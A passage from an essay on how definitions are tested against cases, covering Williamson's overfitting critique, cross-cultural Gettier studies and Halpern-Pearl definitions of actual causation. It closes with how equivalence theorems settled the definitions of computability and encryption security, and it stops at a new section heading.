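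Timothy Williamson gives a more general reason for caution in *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024). He thinks that many of our verdicts come from heuristics, quick rules of thumb that are reliable enough to be useful but sometimes fail. *Heuristics* (2023), a draft of the book's first chapter, describes a heuristic that treats small changes as making no difference. If you hear that Mary was in London and took a step, you assume that she is still in London. This is nearly always right, but if you apply the same rule to a man who is losing his hair one strand at a time, you will never call him bald. A verdict from such a heuristic can therefore be false even when everyone finds it compelling.

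*Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), a draft of his second chapter, explains what goes wrong when philosophers nevertheless try to fit every verdict. Epistemologists have collected scores of cases. If there are 60, and each accepted verdict has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 60 are right is only about 30%. A definition that fits all of them therefore probably fits at least one mistaken verdict.

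In science this causes trouble well beyond the mistaken data point. Suppose the true law is y = x, and someone measures y at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first three readings are correct, but the last is 4 when it should be 3. A cubic curve passes exactly through all four points:

y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)/6.

At x = 10 this curve gives 130, but the true value is 10. The straight line that best fits the four readings by least squares, y = 1.3x − 0.2, misses each of them slightly but gives 12.8 at x = 10. Statisticians say that the cubic overfits the readings. The cubic also makes the bad reading hard to notice, because it passes through all four.

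Williamson sees the same pattern in the search for definitions. Philosophers add an "and" when a counterexample shows that a definition is too wide, and an "or" when one shows that it is too narrow. The definitions get longer and new cases keep refuting them, which reminds him of astronomers adding epicycles to Ptolemy's system. He prefers a simpler theory that fits the known verdicts more loosely, so that doubtful verdicts stand out.

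Williamson doesn't side with Weatherson about knowledge, though one might expect him to. Someone who blames a heuristic for the verdict on Smith would have to identify the heuristic, show independently that people use it, show that it yields this verdict, and explain why "know" still refers to justified true belief rather than to something the heuristic tracks better. Williamson knows of no promising attempt at any of these.

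He also has reasons for rejecting the old definition that don't depend on Gettier's cases. We constantly explain what animals and small children do by what they know, yet it seems out of place to ask whether a toddler's beliefs are justified. And in simple formal models, the definition implies that a person knows exactly the propositions equivalent to "A or B", where A is any truth and B is anything the person justifiably believes. Gettier's second case has this form, where A is that Brown is in Barcelona and B is that Jones owns a Ford. The models assume that anyone who justifiably believes B also justifiably believes "A or B", which is not quite realistic, but they still show that the case is an instance of a general defect. A verdict on one case is much stronger when a different kind of argument supports the same conclusion.

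Williamson conjectures that "know" and "cause" have no correct definitions of the kind philosophers were looking for, so overfitting did not make them reject any. In his view, the main harm from overfitting here was that philosophers spent several decades working on complicated definitions that had no prospect of success.

### Objections to the comparison with science

Williamson's preference for simplicity protects well against scattered errors, such as the one bad reading above, but the errors he attributes to heuristics are systematic. If the instrument had added 1 to every reading, the line y = x + 1 would have fitted perfectly, and its simplicity would not have revealed the fault. A simple definition can likewise fit a biased set of verdicts. To discover such a bias, one needs to know where the verdicts come from, and Williamson's first chapter, on particular heuristics, helps more with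 this than the advice to keep theories simple.

It is also hard to say how simple a definition is. Williamson admits that one can rarely count the adjustable parts of a philosophical theory. He adds that counting them is unreliable even in science, since a wave with only three adjustable numbers can fit all sorts of data if its peaks are close enough together. He and Kit Fine disagree about such a count in Williamson's *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2026). Fine suggests that an extra ingredient in his theory of meaning gives him no additional freedom because it is a fixed constant, like the speed of light. Williamson replies that theorists who don't know a constant's value can still adjust their guesses to suit the data.

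Daniel Greco, in *Biting Bullets*, is more sympathetic. He points out that a theory flexible enough to accommodate any judgement doesn't explain the judgements it accommodates. He also notes that modern AI models have enormous numbers of parameters and don't seem to overfit. Greco reports Williamson's reply that philosophers usually want understanding more than prediction. That is fair for philosophy, but someone who wants a definition of deception for an automatic monitor may care mostly about prediction.

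A reader of Leiter's blog post *Williamson “the bullet-biter”* (2025) raises another objection. The reader grants that competent speakers make mistakes, but argues that these are usually occasional departures from a pattern. When the pattern is robust, a theory of meaning should explain it rather than dismiss it as a mistake. This seems right for definitions that report usage, but it has less force for explications.

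### Do people agree about the cases?

Philosophers long assumed that other people would share their verdicts. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published a test of this assumption on students at Rutgers University. The students read a story in which Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that the Buick was stolen and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it.

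| Students' background | Number | "Only believes" | "Really knows" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 66 | 74% | 26% |
| East Asian | 23 | 43% | 57% |
| Indian subcontinent | 23 | 39% | 61% |

Later studies did not find these differences, which would have suggested that Gettier's verdict was a local custom. With 23 people, the margin of error on each percentage is about 20 points either way. Jennifer Nagel, Valerie San Juan and Raymond Mar (2013) tested a wide range of Gettier cases and found that people, whatever their ethnicity or gender, were less willing to attribute knowledge in them than in matched cases of ordinary true belief. Hamid Seyedsayamdost failed to reproduce the 2001 findings. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan (2015) repeated the story about Jill word for word, with an East Asian sample about two and a half times as large, and found no cultural difference.

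Edouard Machery, Stich (who co-wrote the original study) and colleagues later found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States deny knowledge in some cases of justified true belief. A second study covered 24 sites in 23 countries and 17 languages, and again found this judgement to be widespread. Williamson concludes from the trend of such work that lay people mostly agree with philosophers about thought experiments, provided the experimenters check that participants have understood the story.

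The agreement has limits. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman (2012) found that lay people did attribute knowledge in many Gettier cases and withheld it mainly where the evidence was only apparent. In the fake-barn case, David Colaço and colleagues (2014) found that lay people tended to say the driver knows, though less readily than in ordinary cases of knowledge. Adding more fakes made no difference, and older participants were less inclined to attribute knowledge than younger ones. So the fake-barn case, which posed a problem for the "no false premises" repair, is much weaker evidence than Gettier's own cases.

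Wide agreement on a verdict shows that it isn't held only by a few philosophers who trained together. Agreement alone doesn't prove the verdict true, since everyone might be using the same faulty heuristic. But if a definition is meant to report how people use a word, wide and stable agreement nearly settles the case.

### Sorting a list of test cases

Anyone who writes test cases for a definition should record how much people agree on each verdict. This takes little more than asking several people separately, before they have seen the definition, and asking again with the details of the case changed.

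When nearly everyone agrees about a case, as most philosophers do about Smith's coins, a definition that contradicts their verdict needs a specific justification. Grice had one for "voluntary", and zoologists had one for whales. Without one, the definition fails as a report of usage, however elegant it is.

When competent people disagree about a case, as they do about the fake barns, that case alone shouldn't refute a definition, but it can still be informative. If a definition goes against the majority on ten contested cases that all involve unreliable surroundings, it probably ignores something that matters to people. Adding a clause for each of the ten, however, would likely overfit the definition to those cases.

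A definition may decide some cases either way. Weatherson mentions the view that very obscure or fantastic cases are "spoils to the victor", meaning that whichever theory does best elsewhere should settle them. Michael Bishop (1992), in *The Possibility of Conceptual Clarity in Philosophy*, describes a similarly lenient project, in which a definition has to match only the clear instances and clear non-instances of a term. He doubts that philosophers can achieve even this for the terms that interest them. Some of the cases left open are ordinary. Hansson's lists didn't settle whether a farmer who backs a tractor into his own fence has had a traffic accident, and a road-safety agency could reasonably say no while an insurer says yes.

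How a case is sorted depends on the definition's purpose as well as on how many people agree about the case. A case may be irrelevant to that purpose even if nearly everyone agrees about it. If people are divided about a case that an engineer has to settle before building anything, the engineer can choose a verdict and make it a condition, as Hempel did with entailment.

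## What did decades of test cases do for the definition of causation?

Philosophers have tested definitions of causation against cases for nearly as long as they have tested definitions of knowledge against Gettier cases. Most of the debate is about actual causation, the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about. An example is "David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer," as opposed to the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer. Courts need claims about actual causation to assign responsibility, and programmers need them to trace a failure to a fault.

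Since about 2000, many proposed definitions have been formal. Once someone has described a story with equations, a computer can work out what a definition implies about it. People can still disagree about the equations or the right verdict, but they no longer have to argue about what the definition implies.

### Two rocks and a bottle

Lawyers use a "but for" test, on which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The test gives the wrong answer in a well-known story that *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) takes from L. A. Paul and Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy hadn't thrown. By the but-for test, her throw was not a cause. By common sense it was, and Billy's was not.

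David Lewis, who founded the modern counterfactual theory in 1973, allowed a cause to work through a chain of events, each depending on the one before. His definition still doesn't count Suzy's throw as a cause of the bottle breaking. The last link of the chain is missing, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle even if hers had vanished just before the impact.

The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, an article whose journal version appeared in 2005, describe such stories with structural equations. Each variable stands for something that can happen or fail to happen, and each equation specifies how one variable depends on others. Let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. Then

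- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH.

In the story, ST and BT are both 1, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. To find out what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value, we replace its equation with that value and recalculate the variables that depend on it.

These equations already contain causal information, for instance that the bottle shatters if a rock hits it. Halpern and Pearl deny that this makes their definition circular. They use general knowledge about what leads to what to answer questions about particular events, and they don't claim to explain causation in noncausal terms. This seems fair, since people who disagree about whether Suzy's throw was the cause can still agree that rocks break bottles.

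The variables SH and BH are more suspicious. With only ST, BT and BS, the model is BS = ST or BT, which treats the two throwers alike, so no definition could tell them apart. One could let BS take three values, for "intact", "shattered by Suzy's rock" and "shattered by Billy's rock", but Halpern and Pearl admit that this "borders on cheating". To show that SH and BH do not also build in the answer, they give another model in which the variables refer to times. A throw hits the bottle if it arrives while the bottle is still intact, and the bottle is shattered from then on. The modeller needs to know only that Suzy's throw came first, which a witness could report without any theory of causation. The definition gives the same verdicts on this model.

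### Three versions of one definition

Halpern and Pearl published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. In every version an event X = x, or a combination of events, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. Both the event and the outcome actually happened.
2. The outcome depends on the event in a sense that the versions specify differently.
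3. No smaller part of the combination meets the first two conditions. (Without this, dropping a match and sneezing would be a cause of a forest fire.)

For the second condition, the 2001 version lets us put some of the other variables, W, at any values w, including values they did not have. For some such choice, and some alternative value x′ of X, two things must hold:

- (a) With X = x′ and W = w, the outcome does not happen.
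- (b) With X = x and W = w, the outcome happens, and it still happens if we also put any of the remaining variables back to their actual values.

To test Suzy's throw, we let W be Billy's throw and suppose he doesn't throw. The bottle then shatters if she throws and survives if she doesn't, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw fails the same test. If Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters when he throws, but under (b) we can reset BH to its actual value of 0, and then the bottle survives.

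In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to the 2001 version. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot. C loads and fires his own gun, and the prisoner dies. The equation is D = (A and B) or C, where D is the prisoner's death. If B had shot and C hadn't, the death would have depended on whether A loaded B's gun. Both (a) and (b) hold, so the 2001 version counts loading a gun that was never fired as a cause of death. The 2005 version therefore requires (b) to hold even when only some of the variables in W take their new values. If only C's value changes, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives, so (b) fails and A's loading the gun is no longer a cause.

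Under the 2001 version of the definition, a cause is always a single event. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz relied on this property when they worked out how hard it is to compute causes. The 2005 article claimed that the repaired definition kept the property, but Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that it did not.

Further counterexamples from several authors, rather than any single case, led to the 2015 revision. Halpern had mostly answered them by adding variables or information about what is normal, but he came to find that this was not always satisfactory. The new second condition is much shorter. It requires that, for some alternative value x′ and some set W of other variables, the outcome does not happen when X = x′ and the variables in W keep their actual values. Because the variables in W can no longer be set to non-actual values, part (b)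 holds automatically and is dropped.

Suzy's throw is a cause because if BH is frozen at its actual value, 0 (Billy's rock never hit the bottle), setting ST to 0 makes SH 0 and the bottle survives. Billy's throw is not a cause. If BT is set to 0, Suzy still throws, so SH is 1 whether it is frozen or calculated, and the bottle shatters no matter which other variables are frozen. Billy's throw isn't part of a larger cause either. Any combination of events whose removal would prevent the shattering includes another event, such as Suzy's throw, that is already a cause by itself, so the third condition rules out the combination.

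The 2015 version also changes the verdict in a story from Bas van Fraassen. A major and a sergeant shout "Charge!" at the same moment, and the corporal charges. The corporal follows the major whenever the major gives an order. In 2005 Halpern and Pearl counted both orders as causes on what seemed to them the most obvious model, because the sergeant's order would have mattered if the major had kept quiet. They knew that Jonathan Schaffer and Lewis disagreed. The 2015 version doesn't let us suppose that the major kept quiet when we test the sergeant's order, so it doesn't count that order as a cause. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, reports that most people agree with this verdict.

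But the revision has its own problems. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match, and either match alone would have burned down the forest. Only the pair of matches now counts as a cause, because the forest still burns if we remove one match and hold the other fixed. Halpern suggests that what we ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes. In an example from Brad Weslake, an assassin poisons a victim's coffee only because he is sure that someone has already added an antidote. The victim was never in danger, but the antidote counts as a cause of survival, because the victim dies if we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote.

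| Candidate cause and outcome | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw, broken bottle | cause | cause | cause | cause |
| Billy's throw, broken bottle | no | no | no | no |
| Loading the unfired gun, death | cause | no | no | no |
| One of two sufficient matches, fire | cause | cause | part of a cause | cause |
| Sergeant's order, charge | cause | cause | no | mostly no |
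| Antidote that prompts the poisoning, survival | cause | cause | cause | mostly no |

The later versions fit these verdicts better. Halpern proved that all three versions agree whenever the but-for test is met, and that any part of a cause in the 2015 version is a cause in both earlier ones. The last revision therefore only removed causes. It also made causes easier to compute. Halpern added that he knew of no way to argue convincingly that a definition is the right one.

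### Same equations, different verdicts

Some cases can't be fixed by rewriting the second condition. In a story based on one by Eric Hiddleston, an assassin has a change of heart and doesn't poison the coffee. A bodyguard then puts in an antidote, and the victim survives. Intuitively, the antidote had nothing to do with the victim's survival. Let N be 1 if there is no poison, A be 1 if there is an antidote, and S be 1 if the victim survives. Then S = N or A, and all three are 1. The case of the two matches has the same form, since the fire equals "first match or second match" and all three variables are 1.

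So the two stories have the same equations and the same values. Any definition that uses only these must treat the antidote as it treats a match, but most people call the match a cause and don't call the antidote one. These two judgments, together with the matching equations and values, rule out every definition of this kind. A counterexample to a single definition never rules out as much, because someone can always patch that definition.

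Halpern concluded in 2008 that there must be more to causality than structural equations, and he added defaults, which specify what is normal. A definition can then ignore possibilities that are too abnormal, such as poison in the coffee. But critics have pointed out that it is often unclear what is normal. Another repair is to add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises the poison. If we hold this variable at 0, because nothing was neutralised, and put poison in the coffee, the victim dies. The absence of poison is then a cause by itself, and the antidote is no longer part of the cause. But this repair changes the model rather than the definition, and a modeller may think of it only after noticing that the first model gives an unwelcome answer.

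### The suite of 34 examples

Most authors check a new definition by hand on a few cases they pick themselves. In *Causality & Control Flow*, Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2019) instead published 34 examples with program code, and invited others to test their definitions on them and add more. To avoid cherry-picking, they included every example from Weslake's paper and Halpern's 2015 paper. The examples include forest fires, rock-throwers, poisonings, votes, polluting factories and the firing squad. For each one, they list all the causes under each of three definitions.

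Under their first and simplest definition, a set of events is a sufficient cause if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take, and no smaller set does. The second definition is Halpern's from 2015. The third, their own, modifies the first by tracking control flow, a programmer's term for the order in which a program carries out its steps. The test of whether a set of events guarantees the outcome then excludes every step that did not actually occur. In the coffee story, nobody administered any poison, so the test excludes the step in which an antidote could neutralise it, and the antidote is irrelevant.

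Künnemann and colleagues report that their definition gives satisfactory answers on all 34 examples, judged by the discussions the examples came from. They give no totals for the other two definitions, but they discuss several failures of Halpern's, including the antidotes in both poisoning stories. They also made up a case that Halpern's definition gets wrong. A couple have forgotten whether they agreed to hear Bach or Stravinsky. Both read the same note, which says Bach, and they take the train together if they choose the same concert. They would have travelled together whatever the note said, but Halpern's definition lets us hold one partner's choice at Bach while changing the note to Stravinsky. The partners then choose different concerts and don't travel together, so the definition counts the note's saying Bach as a cause of their travelling together.

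The definition's perfect score of 34 depends partly on how Künnemann and colleagues modelled the examples. Many examples appear in two models, the original and one with added control-flow variables. In the original model of the coffee without poison, the definition still lists the antidote as part of a sufficient cause. It gets the right answer only in the expanded model. Künnemann and colleagues give rules for choosing the extra variables, which limits their freedom, but they concede that in this field "modelling is more art than science".

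The suite does not seem to have become a standard. Seven years later, *A Comprehensive Collection of Vignettes for Actual Causation* (Odenwald, 2026) found that the field still had no agreed collection, and released a new one with code for two popular theories. An appendix to *Cost and Actual Causation* (2017) had already compared three definitions on 66 scenarios. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) checked a new definition against examples from the literature. Researchers therefore report agreement with somewhat different sets of cases.

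Odenwald also wrote the stories out in ordinary language and asked several large language models for their verdicts. None did better than either of the two theories. The comparison gave the theories an advantage, since people had already translated the stories into formal models for them, and theorists have been adjusting their definitions to many of these stories for years. Nobody in this literature has kept a set of cases that theorists could not see while writing their definitions. Without one, it is impossible to tell from a high score whether a definition has the overfitting that Williamson warns about.

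### A dozen examples and 50,745 models

Clark Glymour and colleagues argued in *Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay* (2010) that the roughly one dozen examples discussed in the literature are a tiny and unrepresentative sample. They counted 190,517 possible models with only three possible causes and one effect, each of which either happens or doesn't. If the effect can't influence the causes, 50,745 remain.

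We can reconstruct the smaller number by counting rules. Three causes can occur in eight combinations, and a rule for the effect assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, which gives 2⁸ = 256 rules. Two of these make the effect constant, so that it depends on none of the causes. Counting those two as one gives 255.

The causes may also influence one another, as long as no influence runs in a circle:

- With no influences among them, there is one arrangement.
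- With one influence, there are six choices of which variable affects which. The affected variable either copies the other or reverses it, so this gives 12.
- Two influences can act on the same variable, which can happen in three ways. Of the 16 rules for a variable with two inputs, 10 really use both, so this gives 30.
- Two influences can also act on different variables. There are nine such arrangements with 2 × 2 rules each, which gives 36.
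- With three influences, the causes form one of six orderings. The second variable has 2 possible rules and the third has 10, so this gives 120.

The total is 199, and 199 × 255 = 50,745. (Without the restriction the same method gives 196,337, slightly more than the published figure, so Glymour and colleagues presumably counted a little differently there. The difference doesn't affect their argument.)

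Many of these models are copies of each other, so they may not all raise new issues. We can rename the three causes in six ways and swap 0 and 1 for the four variables in 16 ways, so up to 96 models may differ only in labelling. Dividing 50,745 by 96 still leaves at least 529 different models. Few of them are trivial in the sense that the effect doesn't depend on one of the causes, since 218 of the 255 rules use all three. Merging models can also go too far. In the two poisoning stories and the two matches, relabelling turns "no poison" and "antidote" into two matches, but the usual verdict changes.

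The reply is stronger if it concerns verdicts. When an outcome would not have happened but for an event, all three Halpern-Pearl versions count the event as a cause, and few people would object. The hard cases involve backups, interruptions or several sufficient causes. If every hard case combined a few such patterns, a dozen well-chosen examples might be enough. But nobody has shown this, and Glymour and colleagues argue that cases with more causes create new puzzles.

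In one of their examples, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first disagrees with them, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so they go. The 2005 definition counts the third person's vote to stay as a cause of the round-up, because the outcome would have depended on that vote if the second person had also voted to stay. The last four would then have agreed, so the first person's choice would have won and everyone would still have gone. If the third person had then switched to "go", the last four would no longer have agreed, and the majority would have kept everyone at home. Under the 2015 definition, the third person's vote is still part of a cause in the same simple model. It stops being part of one only when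 we add a variable for which clause of the rule decided the outcome.

The count doesn't prove that any definition is wrong. A simple definition that was right about a dozen varied cases could well be right about thousands more, as a law of physics is. The count is more worrying for definitions already repaired several times, since each repair handled the cases known at the time.

### Beckers starts from a principle

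Beckers thinks that examples alone will never produce agreement, because there are too many of them and even more intuitions about them. Pearl originally defended his definition by its results on problem cases and by an older idea, shared by philosophers and lawyers, that an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of events that is sufficient for the outcome. Beckers complains that later authors, including Halpern and Pearl, forgot this idea as they concentrated on the cases.

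The idea handles the two matches well. The first match alone is sufficient for the fire, and removing it from that set leaves nothing sufficient, so it is a cause. The same is true of the second match. But "sufficient" and "necessary" are hard to define precisely. Beckers formulates six notions of sufficiency and two of necessity, which together give twelve definitions of causation. One of these is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition, while the 2001 and 2005 versions match none of them. This equivalence supports the 2015 version better than another list of successes on test cases would, because nobody designed the principle to fit the rock-throwers or the firing squad.

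Even so, Beckers prefers another of the twelve. Roughly, an event causes an outcome if, together with some other actual events, it is sufficient for the outcome along a particular network of intermediate variables, and some alternative to the event would not have been sufficient along any part of that network. Suzy's throw is sufficient for the bottle to shatter by way of her rock hitting it. If she doesn't throw, the bottle still shatters, but only by way of Billy's rock, which is outside that network, so her throw is a cause.

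To choose among the twelve, Beckers first discards two for having unacceptable properties. He then tests the rest on Halpern and Pearl's own examples, almost always using their verdicts so that he doesn't have to rely on his own intuitions. Finally, he checks which definitions treat six very similar examples consistently. His preferred definition does better than the Halpern-Pearl versions on both tests.

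The second of these tests relies less on intuition, since two people who disagree about every case can still agree that a trivial change shouldn't reverse a verdict. The case of the sergeant and the major shows what such a test might catch. Under the 2015 definition, if the major could have ordered a retreat, the major's order is a cause by itself, because a different order would have prevented the charge. The sergeant's order is then not even part of a cause. But if the officers could only order a charge or stay silent, the major's silence would not have prevented the charge, because the sergeant would still have ordered it. Only the two orders together are then a cause, so the sergeant's order is part of one. It is strange that the verdict on the sergeant's order should depend on an order that nobody gave. A defender of the definition could answer that the two situations really do differ,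 so someone still has to judge which changes are trivial.

Beckers also shows how verdicts on cases can lead definers to reject a good condition. In 2005 Halpern and Pearl considered "strong causation", which adds the requirement that the event would bring about the outcome whatever values the variables in W had. They rejected it as too strong because of two examples. In one, it counted two matches together as a cause of a fire, but neither match alone. Halpern later decided that being part of a cause is enough. In the other, it didn't count the sergeant's order as a cause, but most people don't either, and neither does the 2015 definition. So neither example now counts against strong causation, and Beckers considers the added requirement a proper formulation of sufficiency.

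The principle still left twelve candidate definitions, and Beckers needed examples to choose between most of them. He has also published another definition, based on a legal scholar's reading of the same principle, and leaves the exact relation between the two to future work.

### One concept or several?

Perhaps no definition fits all the cases because "cause" covers more than one relation. Hall distinguishes dependence, where the outcome would not have happened without the event, from production, where the event helps bring about the outcome. Suzy's throw produces the shattering, but the shattering does not depend on her throw. In another of Hall's stories, Suzy flies a bomber and Billy shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but nothing passes from his shot to the target.

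Hall holds that production is transitive, meaning that if A produces B and B produces C then A produces C, while dependence is not. In his example, a doctor gives Billy medicine on Monday for a disease that isn't fatal. A second dose on Tuesday would kill him, but Tuesday's doctor will treat him only if Monday's didn't. The Monday dose causes the absence of a Tuesday dose, and that absence causes Billy to be alive on Wednesday. But the Monday dose doesn't cause him to be alive, since he would have lived without it. Hall connects such failures of transitivity with absences, which can be causes only in the sense of dependence.

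Halpern and Pearl reply that the absence doesn't explain why transitivity fails. Suppose Billy instead starts a treatment on Monday that will kill him if he stops it, so he gets another dose on Tuesday. The equations have the same form and transitivity fails again, although every event in the chain now actually happens. Halpern and Pearl think one definition can capture features of both dependence and production. Their example is a good objection to Hall's explanation, but it doesn't show that ordinary speakers have only one concept of causation.

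Fischer (2021), in *Actual Causation*, divides the field differently, into total, path-changing and contributing causation, and argues that this accounts for a set of cases that have been difficult for theories with a single concept of causation. In one example, an engineer flips a switch, so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again later, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. Under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, the flip is a cause of the arrival if the model has a separate variable for each track, but not if it has one variable for both. With several concepts, one can say under either model that the flip changed the train's path but made no difference to the arrival.

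A theorist who may add a new concept of causation for every difficult case can fit any set of verdicts, so pluralism needs some test besides fitting the verdicts. Hall's claim that production is transitive provides one, since anyone can look for a case where one event produces a second and the second produces a third, but the first does not produce the third. Carnap had a similar test when he split Hempel's notion of confirmation in two, because one can prove from the probability calculus that the two relations obey different laws.

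## When have theorems settled which definition to use?

In the 1930s, logicians agreed on a definition of computation within a few years, whereas philosophers have not agreed on a definition of causation. The logicians used very few test cases. They proved that several definitions had the same extension, and one of those definitions came with an argument for why it had to be right. Cryptographers later had similar success in defining secure encryption. Researchers have since tried to define good reasoning about unproved mathematics in the same way, with mixed results.

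### What a clerk can compute

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given formula of elementary logic is valid. Someone who found such a procedure could present it without defining "procedure", but proving that none exists requires a definition. Logicians had an informal idea of an effective procedure as one that a person can carry out by following fixed rules, without ingenuity.

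Around the beginning of 1934, Alonzo Church proposed that the functions people can calculate effectively are exactly those definable in his lambda calculus, a notation for building functions. Church later reported in a letter that Kurt Gödel found this thoroughly unsatisfactory. Gödel suggested starting from desiderata, by writing down axioms for the generally accepted properties of effective calculation and seeing what followed from them. Church offered to prove that the lambda calculus covered any definition Gödel considered even partly satisfactory. Gödel soon described the general recursive functions, whose values one derives from a set of equations by substitution. Church and Stephen Kleene proved that these are the same functions as Church's, but Gödel was still not convinced.

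He had a good reason, because equivalent definitions can share a mistake. The primitive recursive functions, for example, are built from very simple functions by combining them and by recursions whose number of steps is fixed in advance. They include addition, multiplication, powers and nearly every other function in everyday use. They are also exactly the functions that a program can compute if the number of times each loop runs is fixed before that loop starts. These two different definitions agree, but both are too narrow to include every computable function. We can list the primitive recursive functions of one number as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, and define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Anyone can calculate g(n) by looking up the nth function, applying it to n and adding one. But g differs from every fₙ at n, so g is not primitive recursive.

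Kleene tried to refute Church's definition with the same argument. The argument failed because some lambda-calculus definitions lead to calculations that never end, and no effective method can filter them all out. If the calculation of fₙ(n) never ends, g(n) has no value either. Kleene later wrote that he became a supporter of Church's thesis overnight. His failure was better evidence for the thesis than another equivalence would have been, because he had tried the standard way of showing that such a definition is too narrow.

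Alan Turing's paper *On Computable Numbers* (1936) began instead with what a human clerk does when calculating. The clerk writes symbols on squared paper, which Turing simplified to a long tape of squares. He then argued for several restrictions:

- The clerk uses finitely many symbols, since with infinitely many some would be too alike to tell apart.
- The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance.
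- The clerk has finitely many states of mind that matter to the calculation.
- In one step, the clerk changes at most one symbol and moves only a limited distance along the tape. Larger changes can be split into such steps.
- The clerk's state of mind and the symbols in view determine the next step.

In ordinary addition, for example, the clerk needs to remember only whether to carry a one. To add 58 and 67, the clerk sees 8 and 7, writes 5 and goes into the "carry" state. In that state, the clerk sees 5 and 6, writes 2 and carries again. The last carry becomes the 1 in 125. Turing described simple machines that can imitate any clerk who obeys the restrictions, with one internal configuration for each state of mind. He also outlined a proof that his machines compute the same functions as the lambda calculus. Church and Turing each used their definitions to prove that the procedure Hilbert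 and Ackermann wanted does not exist.

Turing's analysis persuaded Gödel, who said in a 1951 lecture that the most satisfactory way to define a finite procedure was to reduce it to a machine with a finite number of parts, as Turing had done. Turing's restrictions resemble the axioms Gödel had asked for. A reader can judge each one without knowing which functions they allow, and a critic has to find a calculation that violates one. Turing's argument made the equivalence proofs much more useful, because they extended it to Church's and Gödel's definitions, which had no such argument of their own.

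The analysis rests on claims about people, so it isn't a mathematical proof. Emil Post, who independently described a very similar machine in 1936, objected to calling the result a definition, because this would hide the need to keep verifying it. In 2008 Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich came closer to Gödel's suggestion by stating axioms for algorithms in general and proving that any numerical function computable under those axioms is computable by a Turing machine. One can still doubt the axioms, but the step from the axioms to the extension is a theorem.

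### Two definitions of secrecy

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Around 1980 it was natural to call such a cipher secure if nobody could efficiently recover the message from the encrypted text, or ciphertext. But suppose a cipher always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, and an eavesdropper knows the message is either "attack" or "retreat". The eavesdropper can find out which it is by encrypting both words with the published key and seeing which result matches, even though the cipher may be very good at hiding long, unpredictable messages.

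In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed two stronger definitions. A cipher has semantic security if seeing a message's ciphertext gives an efficient attacker no noticeable advantage in working out anything about the message. It has indistinguishability if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than chance at the following game. The attacker picks two messages of the same length, receives an encryption of one, chosen by a coin toss, and guesses which message was encrypted.

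Semantic security is closer to what users want, but it is hard to prove that a cipher has it, because the definition covers every fact about every kind of message. The indistinguishability game is much easier to reason about. Goldwasser and Micali proved that indistinguishability implies semantic security, and Micali, Charles Rackoff and Robert Sloan later proved the converse.

Suppose an attacker has a program that can tell from an encrypted salary whether the salary is above $100,000. Someone without the ciphertext can encrypt a row of zeros with the published key and run the program on the result. If the program did noticeably worse on the zeros, it could be used to distinguish them from an encrypted salary, which indistinguishability rules out. So it must do about as well, which means the real ciphertext was no help. For the converse, suppose an attacker can tell apart encryptions of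 two particular messages, and a sender chooses between these messages by tossing a coin. The attacker can use the ciphertext to guess correctly more than half the time, which nobody could do without it, so the cipher isn't semantically secure.

So one can test a cipher with the simple game and get the guarantee that users wanted. Both definitions also cover all efficient attackers, including those using methods nobody has invented yet. A definition that listed known attacks would have been easy to overfit to those attacks, just as definitions of causation may have been overfit to known stories.

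However, the definitions assume that the attacker can only encrypt messages and look at ciphertexts. Goldwasser and Micali's own cipher encrypts each bit separately, and it satisfies both definitions if a certain problem in number theory is hard. But anyone can turn an encrypted 0 into an encrypted 1, or the reverse, by multiplying it by a number in the published key. If a company answers an offer with an encrypted 1 for "accept", an attacker can change it to "decline" without reading it. If the recipient then reveals the decrypted answer, the attacker knows that the original was the opposite.

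Around 1990 cryptographers therefore proposed definitions under which a cipher must stay secure even if the attacker can obtain decryptions of other ciphertexts. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that this was a practical concern. Some web servers revealed whether a decrypted message had the right format, so he could decrypt a recorded message by sending a server roughly a million altered versions of it. That year Mihir Bellare and colleagues proved that if the attacker can obtain decryptions of everything except the target, indistinguishability holds exactly when the attacker cannot turn the target into an encryption of a related message. The equivalence theorems showed how to define secrecy against a given kind of attacker, but which attackers to allow was an empirical question that experience with real systems helped to answer.

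### Prices that no trader can beat

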